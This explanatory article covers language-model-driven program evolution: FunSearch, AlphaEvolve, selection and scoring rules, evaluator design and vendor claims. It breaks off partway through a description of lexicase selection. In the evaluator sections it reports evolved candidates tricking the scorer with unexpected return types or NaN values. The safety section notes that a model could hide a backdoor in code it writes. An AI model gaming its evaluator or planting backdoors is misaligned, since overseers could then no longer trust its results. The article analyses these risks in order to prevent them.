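# Evolving Libraries of Model-Written Programs: Scoring, Selecting and Retiring Code Across Generations

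## What an evolving program library is

An evolving program library is a collection of programs that a language model writes and repeatedly rewrites, with an automatic test to filter the versions. The technique belongs to evolutionary computation, which borrows variation and selection from biology. In each round, the model produces variants of a program, separate software runs and scores each one, and the variants with better scores become the starting material for the next round. Mathematicians have found new constructions this way, and Google uses a scheduling rule from such a search on its whole fleet of machines.

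### The loop, with a scheduler as the example

A cluster is a group of computers that share a stream of jobs. Each job asks for some processor capacity (CPU) and some memory, and a scheduler has to pick a machine for it. Bad choices strand resources: a machine that has run out of memory can accept no more jobs, however many of its processors stand idle. The program to evolve is a short function that takes one job and one machine and returns a number; the scheduler sends the job to the machine with the highest number. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a search for a function of this kind at Google. On a smaller cluster, with invented figures, the search would go like this:

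1. Write. The search needs a starting program, which can be as crude as a function that returns the same number for every machine. A language model receives that program with its score and an instruction to improve it, and writes a new version, for instance one that prefers the fullest machine on which the job still fits. The new version is a *candidate*. Whatever turns old programs into new ones is the *mutation operator*, here the model together with its prompt.
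2. Run. The *evaluator* is the code, tests or judge that runs a program and returns its score. In this case it replays 100 recorded days of job requests in a simulator, with the candidate ranking the machines. It does so in a sandbox with limits on time and memory, because a fresh candidate may crash or loop forever.
3. Score. The starting program kept 78% of the cluster's capacity busy, averaged over the 100 days. The candidate keeps 81% busy. That number is its *fitness*, the figure by which the search ranks programs.
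4. Select. The candidate stays, since 81 beats 78. Most systems also keep some weaker programs, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that a later version needs.
5. Rewrite. The survivors go back into the prompt and the model writes new candidates from them. The cycle repeats, often thousands of times, until the budget runs out or the score stops rising.

The function that Google's search arrived at fits in seven lines. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free CPU that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The function returns

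score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

The last two terms add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and to more otherwise, so the rule favours machines where the job would take equal shares of the free processors and free memory. A job that needs 2 processors and 8 GB scores −3 on a machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free. It scores about −7.5 on a machine with 16 processors and 10 GB free. The lower score is sensible because placing the job there would leave 14 processors with only 2 GB of memory. Between two balanced machines, the first two terms favour the emptier one, the opposite of the candidate in step 1. Google's cluster manager, Borg, applies the function only to machines that can already run the job, so a poor ranking can waste capacity but cannot put a job where it does not fit.

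### Fitness, ancestry and the two sets of tests

An evaluator often measures several things. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), an open-source system of the same family, defines evaluation as a function *h* that maps each program to a list of *d* numbers, such as running time, memory use and the value of the objective. Fitness is then a single non-negative number, usually the main entry in that list, and a program that fails to run gets zero. For the scheduler, *h* might return the busy share of the cluster and the time the function takes per decision, with only the first counting as fitness. Fitness stands in for usefulness, and anything the designers neither include in it nor impose as a separate limit does not affect which programs survive.

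One round of writing, scoring and selecting programs is called a *generation*. The word fits older systems better than newer ones. AlphaEvolve, for example, writes and tests many candidates in parallel without waiting for a round to finish.

A program's *lineage* is its chain of ancestors and descendants. Assumpção and colleagues give each program one parent, the program the model was editing, so the population forms a set of family trees. Other programs may appear in the prompt as inspiration without counting as parents. Their system also copies good programs between separate subpopulations and clears each copy's parent record, so the family tree can't be used to trace a program's ancestry back past a copy.

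The 100 recorded days in the example are the *selection set*, the test items whose results decide which programs survive. A *held-out set* consists of items that the search never uses for selection or for feedback to the model, such as 20 later days that the engineers put aside before starting. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used such a split for online bin packing, a problem closely related to job scheduling in which items arrive one at a time and have to go into as few bins as possible. They evolved a packing rule on generated problems with as many items as those in the first of four standard benchmarks, and tested it on all four only after the search had ended. On the first benchmark, the evolved rule used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, while best fit, the common rule that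 puts each item into the tightest space available, used 5.81% more. On the fourth, which had far more items per problem than the search had used, the evolved rule used 2.47% more bins than the bound and best fit used 4.94% more. The evolved rule's advantage was larger on these bigger problems, which a score on the selection set alone could not have shown.

### From random edits to language models

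Alan Turing raised the idea of evolving programs in 1950. It became a field, genetic programming, largely through John Koza's books, beginning with *Genetic Programming* in 1992. Koza's method stores programs as trees and changes them at random. Crossover swaps a branch of one program for a branch of another, and mutation replaces a random branch with random code. Random changes work poorly on code because a single wrong symbol can ruin a program, whereas a small change to a number in a neural network usually changes its behaviour only a little.

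In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) replaced random edits with edits proposed by a language model. The model had learned from records of changes human programmers made to code, so its edits resembled ones a person might make. To compare the two methods, the researchers took a correct function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, and planted up to five bugs in it (four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor). Each method had to fix every bug in a single edit. Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially as bugs were added, and with all five it produced no working program in 100,000 attempts. The language model could still fix all five. The test somewhat favored the model, because misnamed variables are common in the records it trained on. Still, the result shows that a model can make several coordinated changes at once,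 which random editing almost never does. In the main experiment, the same approach started from one mediocre hand-written program and produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs that build simulated walking robots.

In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch (Romera-Paredes et al.) applied the method to open problems. It evolved single short functions, and its results included a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three on a line, larger than any such set known before. Only 4 of 140 independent runs found a set of this size. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve extended the search from one function to whole files of hundreds of lines.

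### Populations and libraries

Both DeepMind systems keep their programs in a *population*, which their papers call a program database. The programs in a population compete on one task, and the user typically wants only the best one when the search ends. A *program library* is a lasting store of programs, usually for different tasks, that later work can call or build on.

Researchers have wanted libraries for nearly as long as genetic programming has existed. Koza's second book, published in 1994, was subtitled *automatic discovery of reusable programs*. Lehman and colleagues list several early attempts, including mining a population for recurring fragments and applying solutions of old problems to new ones. They judged that none of these had let genetic programming work at scale in ordinary programming languages without extensive tailoring to each problem.

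The idea has returned under the name of skills in language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with helper scripts, that an agent opens when a task calls for it. Lecture notes from the University of Virginia in 2026 describe EvoSkill, a system that evolves such folders. One agent attempts tasks with the current skills, a second studies the failures and proposes a new skill or a change to an old one, and a third writes it. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 67.9% on a test of questions about roughly 89,000 pages of US Treasury documents. A skill evolved for one web-search benchmark also raised accuracy on another by 5.3 points without adaptation. According to the notes, this suggests that evolved skills capture general abilities, but one skill tested on one new benchmark is weak evidence for that.

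According to the notes, EvoSkill keeps a new skill only if it improves performance on held-out validation questions. This rule is sensible, but the label "held-out validation" is misleading because the questions are used to choose which skills survive, which makes them a selection set. Part of a surviving skill's measured improvement may therefore be luck on those particular questions.

A fault can also affect more programs in a library than in a population. Suppose the scheduler and the billing system both call a helper function that estimates how much memory a job will need. A new version that overestimates slightly might improve the scheduler's score, because fewer machines run out of memory, but also make the billing system overcharge every customer. In a population of schedulers, the fault would have affected only one program. Removing the helper is also hard, because everything that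 calls it would stop working.

### Readable programs as a route to safety

Some writers on AI safety have proposed that an opaque model write a readable program, which people inspect and then use to produce the answers. A large neural network gives its users little to inspect, and much of what people want from AI is harder to check than a mathematical proof, which anyone with the training can verify without trusting the mathematician. It is more like a chess move, which you can accept only if you trust the player or are about as good yourself. The writers' standard example is medical advice. Nobody can test a chatbot on every possible input, so nobody can be certain that it will never recommend homeopathy, but one might be able to prove that a rule-based advice program never will.

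Critics doubt that readable programs exist for the tasks that matter. Strong chess play seems to require judgements based only on a statistical link with winning, and hand-built rule systems have long tended to fail on unusual cases. Defenders answer that a program may contain rules of thumb as long as a person can understand each one, and that an explicit search procedure around a small neural network would already leave less to decipher. They add that a full explanation of a network would amount to a readable program, so anyone who thinks readable programs are impossible should also give up on explaining networks. This seems right about whether such programs exist, but it doesn't show that a model could find them with reasonable effort. A model could also hide a backdoor in the code it writes, which would defeat the scheme unless the inspectors were good enough to find it.

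Evolutionary search already puts the proposal into practice on small problems. Google preferred AlphaEvolve's scheduling function to one from deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network. Novikov and colleagues say the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. In another case, a program from FunSearch raised a lower bound in the underlying problem from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the program and saw that it treated certain groups of coordinates alike, which pointed them to a symmetry they had not known about. They then restricted the search to symmetric solutions and raised the bound to 2.2202.

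The seven-line scheduling function is easy to read, but its variable names are misleading. It stores *c* and *m* under names containing the word "residual", which normally means what is left over, when they hold the share that the job would take. Larger changes are harder to follow. AlphaEvolve's improvements to a matrix-multiplication search, for example, took 15 successive mutations and changed the optimizer, the loss function and the range of settings to try. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies* (2023) measures readability by having one copy of a language model explain a program in plain language and another copy try to rebuild the program from the explanation. This test costs little to run, but a person may still not understand a program that one model can explain to another.

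People also read the programs only late in the process. FunSearch's results took on the order of a million samples from the model, too many for any team to read, so people inspect only the few programs that survive the evaluator's selection. If the evaluator rewards the wrong thing, those programs will be good at the wrong thing, even if their code is easy to read. Code does have a safety advantage over networks, but the quality of the score used to select the code limits that advantage.

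### Three questions about a surviving program

*Did it score well?* The evaluator answers this one directly. The candidate scheduler reached 81% on the selection set and its predecessor 78%.

*Is it reliable?* Reliability is the probability that a program does its task correctly on an input drawn from its intended use. For the scheduler, an input might be a day's worth of jobs, and "correctly" might mean that every job starts before its deadline. A scheduler can average 81% and still fail badly one day in twenty. Google's formula divides by *c* and by *m*, so a job that requested no CPU or no memory would cause a division by zero. Borg may never pass it such a job. But on a cluster where such jobs occasionally appeared, the formula could still score well in a simulator that replayed only days without one, and the fault would go undetected.

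A program can run without errors and score well but still not do what its designers wanted. For example, a scheduler might keep processors busy by filling every gap with small jobs while large, awkward ones wait, and the users with large jobs would be right to complain. Sometimes such a program exploits a flaw in the evaluator, but often the designers never wrote down what they cared about.

Google's engineers had evidence beyond the simulator. They tested the function on recent workloads that the search had not used, and after deployment they found that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources. This is good evidence of a real gain, but it doesn't show whether some users' jobs now wait longer.

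A diagram by Novikov and colleagues shows the human defining the "what" and AlphaEvolve working out the "how". Defining the "what" can be the slow part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, reports that the experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would steer the search towards valid solutions.

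## Generating new versions with a language model

Most systems show the language model more than the parent program and its score. The prompt may also contain other earlier programs, their outputs or error messages, a description of the problem, and sometimes a relevant research paper. The model writes the new version (the child) either as a complete program or as a *diff*, a list of edits to apply to the parent.

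Genetic programming makes random swaps without using the evaluator's reports, whereas a language model can use them to decide what to change. For example, if a report shows that a scheduler left 14 processors idle on a machine that had run out of memory, the model can find the line that ignores memory and rewrite it, though it may guess wrong.

Another drawback of the older method, according to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, is that its users have to choose a set of allowed mutations for each new problem, and choosing well takes some knowledge of what a solution might look like. A language model applies the same general knowledge of code to every task. But that knowledge also biases the search, because the model tends to write the kind of code people write and may seldom produce good but unusual programs.

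### FunSearch step by step

FunSearch gave its model a narrow task. One example is its work on the cap set problem, which involves finding large sets of points with no three on a line. The points come from a grid with three positions along each dimension. In eight dimensions the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points, so there are far too many possible sets to try them all.

The researchers first wrote a *skeleton*, the part of the program that never changes. It starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that does not complete a line, until no more points fit. The model writes only the function `priority`, which takes a point and returns a number. The starting version returns the same number for every point. Any version that runs produces a valid cap set, though a bad version produces a smaller one.

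Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that a skeleton improved results significantly, because the model doesn't have to write the familiar code and has fewer chances to make mistakes in it. A skeleton can also exclude good programs. This isn't a problem for cap sets, because the skeleton will build any valid set whose members `priority` ranks above all other points.

For each prompt, FunSearch takes two earlier versions of the function, puts the lower-scoring one first and renames them `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`. Below them it adds the header of `priority_v2`, and Codey, a Google model trained on a large body of code, writes the body. The prompt looks like a series of improving versions, so a plausible continuation is an even better version. The order shows which version scored higher but not by how much. Using two earlier versions worked better than using one, and adding more helped little.

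FunSearch chooses those two parents in several steps. It divides the population into *islands*, separate groups that each start from a copy of the initial program. It picks an island at random, takes both parents from it and adds the child to it. A run with ten islands is therefore much like ten smaller searches in parallel. If one gets stuck with programs that no small change improves, the others continue.

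Within an island, programs with the same score on every test input form a *cluster*. FunSearch chooses a cluster first and then a program inside it. Without that step, a program that the model had copied 50 times with different variable names would be 50 times as likely to become a parent. If *s*ᵢ is the score of cluster *i*, usually an average over the test inputs, the probability of choosing it is

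*P*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*), with *T* = *T*₀ · (1 − (*n* mod *N*)/*N*)

Here *n* is the number of programs on the island, and *T*₀ and *N* are constants that the researchers set. The temperature *T* controls how strongly the formula favours high scores. For example, if three clusters have scores of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.78 and *T*₀ is 0.02, their chances of being chosen at the start of a cycle are 55%, 33% and 12%. Three quarters of the way through, *T* has dropped to 0.005 and the chances are 88%, 12% and 0.2%. When *n* reaches the next multiple of *N*, the temperature returns to *T*₀, which raises the weaker clusters' chances again.

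Inside the chosen cluster, FunSearch favours short programs. It rescales each program's length *L* to (*L* − *L*min)/*L*max and selects the program with probability proportional to exp(−rescaled length/*T*′), where *T*′ is another constant. If *T*′ is 1 and the cluster holds two programs with the same scores, one of 300 characters and one of 600, the shorter has a 62% chance of selection. (The formula printed in the paper uses negative lengths throughout, which taken literally would favour the longer program, so the version here follows the paper's description instead.) Romera-Paredes and colleagues think that short programs helped the method scale to large problems. A few lines of code generate the largest construction they found, which has 237,984 vectors.

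Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best program and empties the worse half. Each empty island restarts with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This spreads good programs and gives promising islands more time. But a slow-starting idea can disappear before it produces high-scoring programs, and after a few resets many islands may descend from a single program.

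The 512-point cap set in eight dimensions beat the previous best of 496, but only 4 of the 140 runs found it. At that rate, ten runs would have about a one in four chance of finding it, so a single failed run is poor evidence that a problem is beyond the method. Other problems were much easier. In a search for a blueprint that combines small cap sets into large ones, 60% of runs found a complete one, and every run improved on the earlier bound.

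FunSearch typically ran 15 copies of the model alongside 150 evaluators. The researchers preferred a fast model to a better but slower one, and the results did not depend much on which model they used. They think the model makes little use of what the problem is about, and treat it as a source of varied, working code and occasional interesting ideas.

### AlphaEvolve: larger edits from stronger models

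AlphaEvolve relies much more on the model's understanding. Novikov and colleagues compare it with FunSearch on these points:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved code | One Python function, 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Model | Small; larger ones bring no benefit | Stronger models give better results |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
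| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs, scores, outputs, background material |
| Evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Scores | One | Several |

AlphaEvolve's users put comment lines around the parts of their code that may change, and everything outside those blocks serves as the skeleton. For longer code, AlphaEvolve asks the model for a diff, in which each edit quotes the exact lines to replace and then gives the new ones. The model doesn't have to copy out hundreds of unchanged lines, any of which it could damage by accident, and unrelated changes are easier to spot. But an edit fails if the quoted lines don't match the file. When the code is short or needs a thorough change, users can have the model write out the whole block.

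In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the system prompts the model to improve an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier program that classified 79.6% of images correctly, the current one, which classifies 86.2% correctly, and a request for a new idea. The model first writes that the network is too simple and needs some protection against memorising its training images. Its edits then add layers and switch to a training method with weight decay, a standard remedy for memorisation.

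The prompts can evolve as well. The model suggests instructions and background to include in them, and AlphaEvolve stores these suggestions in a database separate from the programs. It uses two models to write new programs. Gemini 2.0 Flash is faster and generates most of the candidates, while Gemini 2.0 Pro is slower but occasionally contributes a better idea.

Novikov and colleagues give few details of the program database, which combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an older algorithm that sorts programs by their characteristics and keeps the best of each kind. For example, it might keep the best short program and the best fast one, even if neither has the highest score overall. They also found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results on the one measure they cared about. They guess that this happens because programs that excel in different ways tend to have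 different structures, so showing the model several of them in a prompt leads it to write more varied new programs.

The user also decides what kind of program to evolve. For a geometry problem, the program could construct the answer directly, as in FunSearch, or search for it. Novikov and colleagues suspect that direct construction works better when the answer is highly symmetric, and search when it is not. For many of their mathematical problems, they evolved search procedures with a fixed time budget, such as 1,000 seconds, and started each from the best answer found so far. Early procedures made large improvements to poor answers, while later ones specialised in small refinements. The final answer often came from a series of programs, and the last one might do badly if started from scratch.

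The researchers tested which parts mattered by removing them one at a time on two tasks, matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch another of the same size. One version gave the model the original program every time, so nothing evolved. Others left out the background in the prompt, the evolution of prompts, the freedom to change the whole file, or the stronger model. Each removal made the results worse. This supports the design, but two mathematical tasks are limited evidence for a system meant for general use.

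The best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications of single numbers. AlphaEvolve evolved an optimization program that found a method using 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Unlike earlier methods with fewer than 49, this one works recursively on larger matrices, so the number of multiplications for *n*×*n* matrices grows roughly as *n*^2.793, compared with *n*^2.807 for Strassen's. AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes. For some sizes, the researchers improved the results by adding their own ideas to the starting program.

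AlphaEvolve was also tested on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. Some of the gains are clear. For example, the side of the smallest known hexagon that can hold a given number of unit hexagons fell from 4.000 to 3.942. Other gains are tiny, such as lowering a bound in a problem of Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. The improvements are better evidence of discovery than the matches, because published answers may have been in the model's training data.

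The constructions are public, so anyone can check them. Novikov and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve sped up a central matrix operation in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%, and they credit it with a simpler circuit for Google's AI chips. Google measured these engineering gains on its own systems, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurements.

### The general release and Google's claims in 2026

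*AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for selected customers in December 2025. Google made it generally available on 9 July 2026. The customer supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which can run on the customer's own machines. Google's service sends out candidate programs and receives only their scores, so a company can keep its test data private. But the company has to write a good evaluator, because Google's model can't make up for a bad one.

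With the release, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, published results from Google and from early customers. All of them are the companies' own claims. A selection:

| Organisation | Task | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Extra data writes in its Spanner database | 20% fewer |
| Google | Storage that software takes up | Nearly 9% less |
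| Google | Quantum circuits for simulating molecules | Error rates ten times lower |
| Google | Predicting 20 categories of natural disaster risk | 5% more accurate |
| PacBio | Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants |
| Klarna | Training a machine-learning model | Twice the throughput |
| FM Logistic | Routes through a warehouse | 10.4% better |
| Coolblue | Forecasting demand over 28 days | Error more than 5% lower |
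| Kinaxis | Forecasting on benchmark data | Over 22% better accuracy, over 90% less running time |

Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*, repeats many of these figures for the trade press but doesn't test them. Google's announcement rarely explains how the companies measured a gain, or whether the final measurement used data that the search had not used. Klarna's search went through nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks, so a high score could easily be due to luck. Google also chose which customers to feature, and a launch announcement is unlikely to include searches that found nothing. The claims are plausible, and some customers have published longer accounts, but a prospective user can't tell from these claims how often the method works.

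Researchers at Old Dominion University report that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the Kannisto model, a mortality formula from the 1990s, without any prior knowledge of the literature. This claim is especially doubtful because, even if they left that literature out of the prompt, Gemini's training data very likely included it. Recall explains the result at least as well as rediscovery does.

Google also mentions work on electricity grids, but Kohli, its cloud division's chief scientist, claims only that the work has shown potential in simulation. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes using AlphaEvolve to establish new limits on how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to certain problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem. The mathematical evidence is stronger because other mathematicians can check such a result line by line.

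### What other systems change

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, and several groups have built similar open systems. OpenEvolve follows the published design closely. ShinkaEvolve is designed to use fewer samples. It discards near-duplicates of existing programs before evaluation, and it sends more requests to the models that have recently produced good children.

CodeEvolve combines islands with interchangeable models, including open-weight ones. Assumpção and colleagues report that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems and outperformed OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 with the same budget. They tested their own system, so an outside replication would be stronger evidence.

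EvoX (2026) also evolves the strategy for selecting programs. In FunSearch, people fixed the sampling formula and its constants in advance. EvoX tries to improve such rules during the search, which makes sense because a rule that works early may be wrong later. Selection rules are harder to judge than programs because testing one takes a whole stretch of search instead of a single evaluation.

In ImprovEvolve, the model writes a program with two routines, one that improves a given solution and one that disturbs it. A fixed outer loop alternates between them. AlphaEvolve arrived at similar polishing programs, but ImprovEvolve separates these roles from the start.

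In all these systems the model stays the same, and any lessons from the search have to fit into the prompt. EvoTune, described in *Algorithm discovery with LLMs* (Šurina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025), also trains the model. It alternates between evolutionary search and reinforcement learning, which uses the scores of earlier programs to make the model more likely to write good ones. Thousands of programs can then influence the next candidate, whereas a prompt has room for only a few. But the training requires access to the model's weights and takes extra computing time. It could also lead the model to repeat one successful style or exploit a flaw in the evaluator.

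### Which models are good at it

The choice of model had little effect on FunSearch's results but a considerable effect on AlphaEvolve's. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran one simple evolutionary loop with 15 models to see what makes some better than others. They used eight tasks, two each in route planning, prompt writing, equation fitting and bin packing. Only the equation-fitting and bin-packing tasks evolve code. They ran each model on each task twice, with a standard run of 30 generations of 10 candidates, which produced about 72,000 candidates in total.

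Each model first attempted the tasks without evolution and was scored on the best of 12 tries. Models that did well at this stage tended to do well after evolution, but there were large exceptions. GPT-4o had the best average on direct attempts, 53.3 on a normalised scale, and reached 77.4 with evolution. Mistral-24B-Instruct rose from 42.8 to 81.6, the highest final average. DeepSeek-V3 led after the first generation but finished fifth.

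Successful runs improved often and in small steps. Zhang and colleagues define a *breakthrough* as a new best score, and the rate of breakthroughs explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as a model's direct ability did. This is partly true by definition, because a run's final score is its starting score plus the gains from its breakthroughs, so a run with many of them usually ends high.

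The *local refinement rate*, the share of valid children that beat the parents in their prompt, is more informative. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts the final score from a model's direct ability and the average distance between parent and child. Greater distance predicted a lower score, with a standardised coefficient of −0.33. When they added the refinement rate, its coefficient was 0.53 and the one for distance shrank to −0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. The regression then explained 37% of the variation in final scores, up from 20%. Large rewrites therefore seem to do badly because they rarely improve on the parent, with no further penalty for their size.

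Novelty, measured as a solution's distance from the most similar earlier one, did not predict the final score. For packing rules, the researchers compared the programs' behavior on a fixed set of test cases, so renaming variables did not make a program count as new. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-7B-Instruct were similarly good at solving a 60-city route problem directly. Gemini's solutions gradually gathered in one region and kept improving, while Mistral's stayed novel and scattered without getting much better.

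Novelty did help when the current solutions were already close together. To measure how close they were, Zhang and colleagues place every solution on a map and compute

*g*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), *q*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ / Σₖ *g*ₖ, *H* = −Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is the position of solution *i* and *K* is a function that is large for near neighbours and close to zero for distant ones. With every weight *w*ⱼ set to 1, a high *H* is supposed to mean that a generation is spread out. This works if *i* runs over the whole map and *j* over the current generation. If both run over the same ten solutions, ten identical ones and ten completely unrelated ones get the same value, the maximum of log 10. The definition in the main text leaves the choice open, so this finding is less secure than the one about refinement.

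An experiment supports the correlations. Zhang and colleagues paired models with similar direct ability but different refinement rates, and let the weaker refiner write a growing share of the candidates. As its share grew, results worsened steadily on the 60-city problem and on bin packing. The decline on prompt writing was smaller and less regular. The researchers acknowledge that the two models may differ in other ways, and they regard refinement as a property of the whole system, including the prompt and sampling settings.

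Their loop also gave novelty little chance to help. It kept at most the 40 best solutions and drew parents only from the top fifth, so an original program with a poor first score could never become a parent. FunSearch's islands and AlphaEvolve's database are designed to protect such programs. The runs were also short, at 300 candidates compared with the thousands that AlphaEvolve uses, and the models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and others of that period) are now several generations old. For a short search with strict selection, the study gives good reason to pick a model that refines reliably, but novelty could matter more in a long search with islands.

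AlphaEvolve pairs a weaker model with a stronger one because the weaker model writes more candidates in the same time. The mixing experiment held the number of candidates fixed, so it could not have shown this advantage.

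## Turning tests into a fitness score

The evaluator's score determines which candidates survive, whichever model wrote them. Most scores combine several measurements, and the safest order is to check first whether a candidate is valid, then whether its answers are right, and only then its speed, resource use or length.

### Validity first, speed last

Validity checks are yes-or-no conditions, for example that the program runs, finishes in time and returns the right kind of value. The last check is easy to neglect. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that AlphaEvolve's candidates sometimes raised their score by returning an unexpected type, which tricked the evaluation function. Odd values can also trick it. In Python, "not a number" (NaN) is never greater than any limit, so a check that rejects errors above 0.1 accepts an error of NaN.

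Other conditions depend on the task. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three open evolutionary systems on ten problems from computer systems research. One problem concerns spot instances, which are cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less than ordinary ones but can be taken back by the provider at any moment. The evolved program decides when a job should use them. Its fitness is the money it saves, and it is valid only if every job meets its deadline. In a version with several cloud regions, some early candidates looked promising because they cut costs aggressively, but they failed because they could not make up their accumulated delays in time. Without the deadline rule, the search might well have kept them.

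An invalid candidate needs a lower score than every valid one. Zero is low enough when fitness is the fraction of a cluster in use. But if fitness is a negative cost, such as −40 for a policy that costs $40, a program that crashes and scores zero will beat every valid program. Giving invalid candidates a score of minus infinity is safe in both cases.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, a simple rule puts correctness ahead of speed. Let *c* be the share of tests that a program passes and *s* a speed score between 0 and 1. Then

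*F* = −∞ if the program is invalid, *c* if *c* < 1, and 1 + *s* if *c* = 1

A program that passes 99 of 100 tests scores 0.99 no matter how fast it is, while even the slowest program that passes all of them scores at least 1. But if one of the tests is wrong, correct programs will fail it, so they stay below 1 and their speed never counts.

Systems differ in how strictly they apply such rules. ShinkaEvolve uses only correct programs as parents, while OpenEvolve has no such requirement. Neither system did better on all of Cheng and colleagues' problems, and they differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the requirement's effect. In principle, the requirement avoids using model calls on broken programs, but it also discards some that need only one correction to work.

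### Smooth scores and what a sum can hide

Early in a search, most candidates are poor, and the score has to distinguish the slightly better ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* discusses the problem of arranging cylinders so that they touch. Counting the touching cylinders would give the same score whether two cylinders narrowly miss each other or are far apart. A score that rises as the gap closes would rank the near miss higher, and the next candidate could start from there. Continuous scores of this kind guided AlphaEvolve better in some cases, although the search sometimes moved toward trivial solutions that the mathematicians did not want.

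Partial credit can also help with ordinary code. Pinna, Ravalico and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of Genetic Improvement for Large Language Models-Generated Code*, took programs that four language models had written for 25 standard problems and evolved them further with grammar-based edits. Their fitness function measures how wrong each answer is, while an earlier version of the method only counted the tests passed. Where a model had not fully solved a problem, evolution significantly improved its program in 50% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers also changed the selection method, so the improvement can't be credited to the smoother score alone, and an improved program may still be wrong.

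Scoring a program by how close its output is to the right answer can also mislead. Suppose the task is to count the days between two dates, and most of the test pairs are about a month apart. A program that always returns 30 will be close on most of them, so it will score higher than a program that has the right logic but reports hours, which only needs to divide its result by 24.

Many evaluators add their measurements together with weights. One of Cheng and colleagues' problems was to reorder a table so that a language model reading it row by row can reuse more of its earlier computation. The *hit rate* is the share it can reuse, and the fitness was

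0.95 × hit rate + 0.05 × 1/(1 + running time)

The paper calls this an equally weighted average, but the weights are 19 to 1. The trade-off between speed and hit rate also changes with the running time. If the time is in seconds, cutting it from 10 to 1 raises the score by 0.020, enough to offset a loss of 2.2 percentage points in hit rate. Cutting it from 100 to 10 offsets a loss of only 0.4 points. Few people would choose that trade-off deliberately, and it is hard to see in the formula.

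A sum or average over test cases also doesn't show where a program does badly. The hit rate here is an average over five datasets, so a candidate can rank higher after losing four points on one dataset and gaining five on another. The best policy for spot instances in a single region saved 6% more on average than the published one, and up to 35% more on individual recordings. With such a wide spread, it may have done worse than the published policy on some recordings.

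Any requirement that a program must always meet should therefore be a condition instead of a term in the sum. Cheng and colleagues did this for the table problem by requiring the program to change only the order of the rows and fields. Their evaluator also reported the hit rate for each dataset separately, so a person could see losses that did not show in the combined score.

### Cheap tests first

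Running every test on every candidate wastes time, because a few tests are enough to rule out most candidates. An *evaluation cascade* runs the quickest tests first and drops any candidate that fails them. Checking validity first and speed last suits a cascade, since a syntax check takes milliseconds and a full simulation may take hours.

*Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a cascade of tests for evolving a *harness*, the software that surrounds a language-model agent and gives it tools. The system first checks that a new harness can run and record its actions. Optional checks then test whether each change has its intended effect. Next, the agent uses the new harness to attempt a screening set of tasks, and finally the full validation set. The new harness replaces the old one only if the records are valid, no run is missing and its overall pass rate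 exceeds the baseline.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) recommends scoring every candidate on a small set of questions and only the top 20% on a larger one. It estimates that this halves the cost compared with scoring every candidate on the larger set. For example, if the small set costs 30% as much to run as the large one, the average cost per candidate is 30% + 20% = 50% of the cost of running the large set.

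Screening programs on smaller tests saves computation but can reject good programs. A scheduler that needs a day to learn the pattern of jobs might do poorly in a ten-minute simulation but beat its rivals in a 100-day one. Scores from small test sets are also noisier, so luck decides more of the close cases. If each of three screening stages wrongly rejects 10% of the best candidates that reach it, about 27% of them never get to the full test. This loss goes unnoticed because the search doesn't run the full test on rejected programs, but running it on a few chosen at random would give an estimate.

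### Selecting on individual tests

*Lexicase selection*, which Spector introduced in 2012 for genetic programming, chooses parents without adding up their test results. The procedure for choosing one parent, as *The Environmental Discontinuity Hypothesis for Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (2022) describes it, is:

1. Put the tests in random order and all the programs in a pool.
2. Keep only the programs that do best on the first test.
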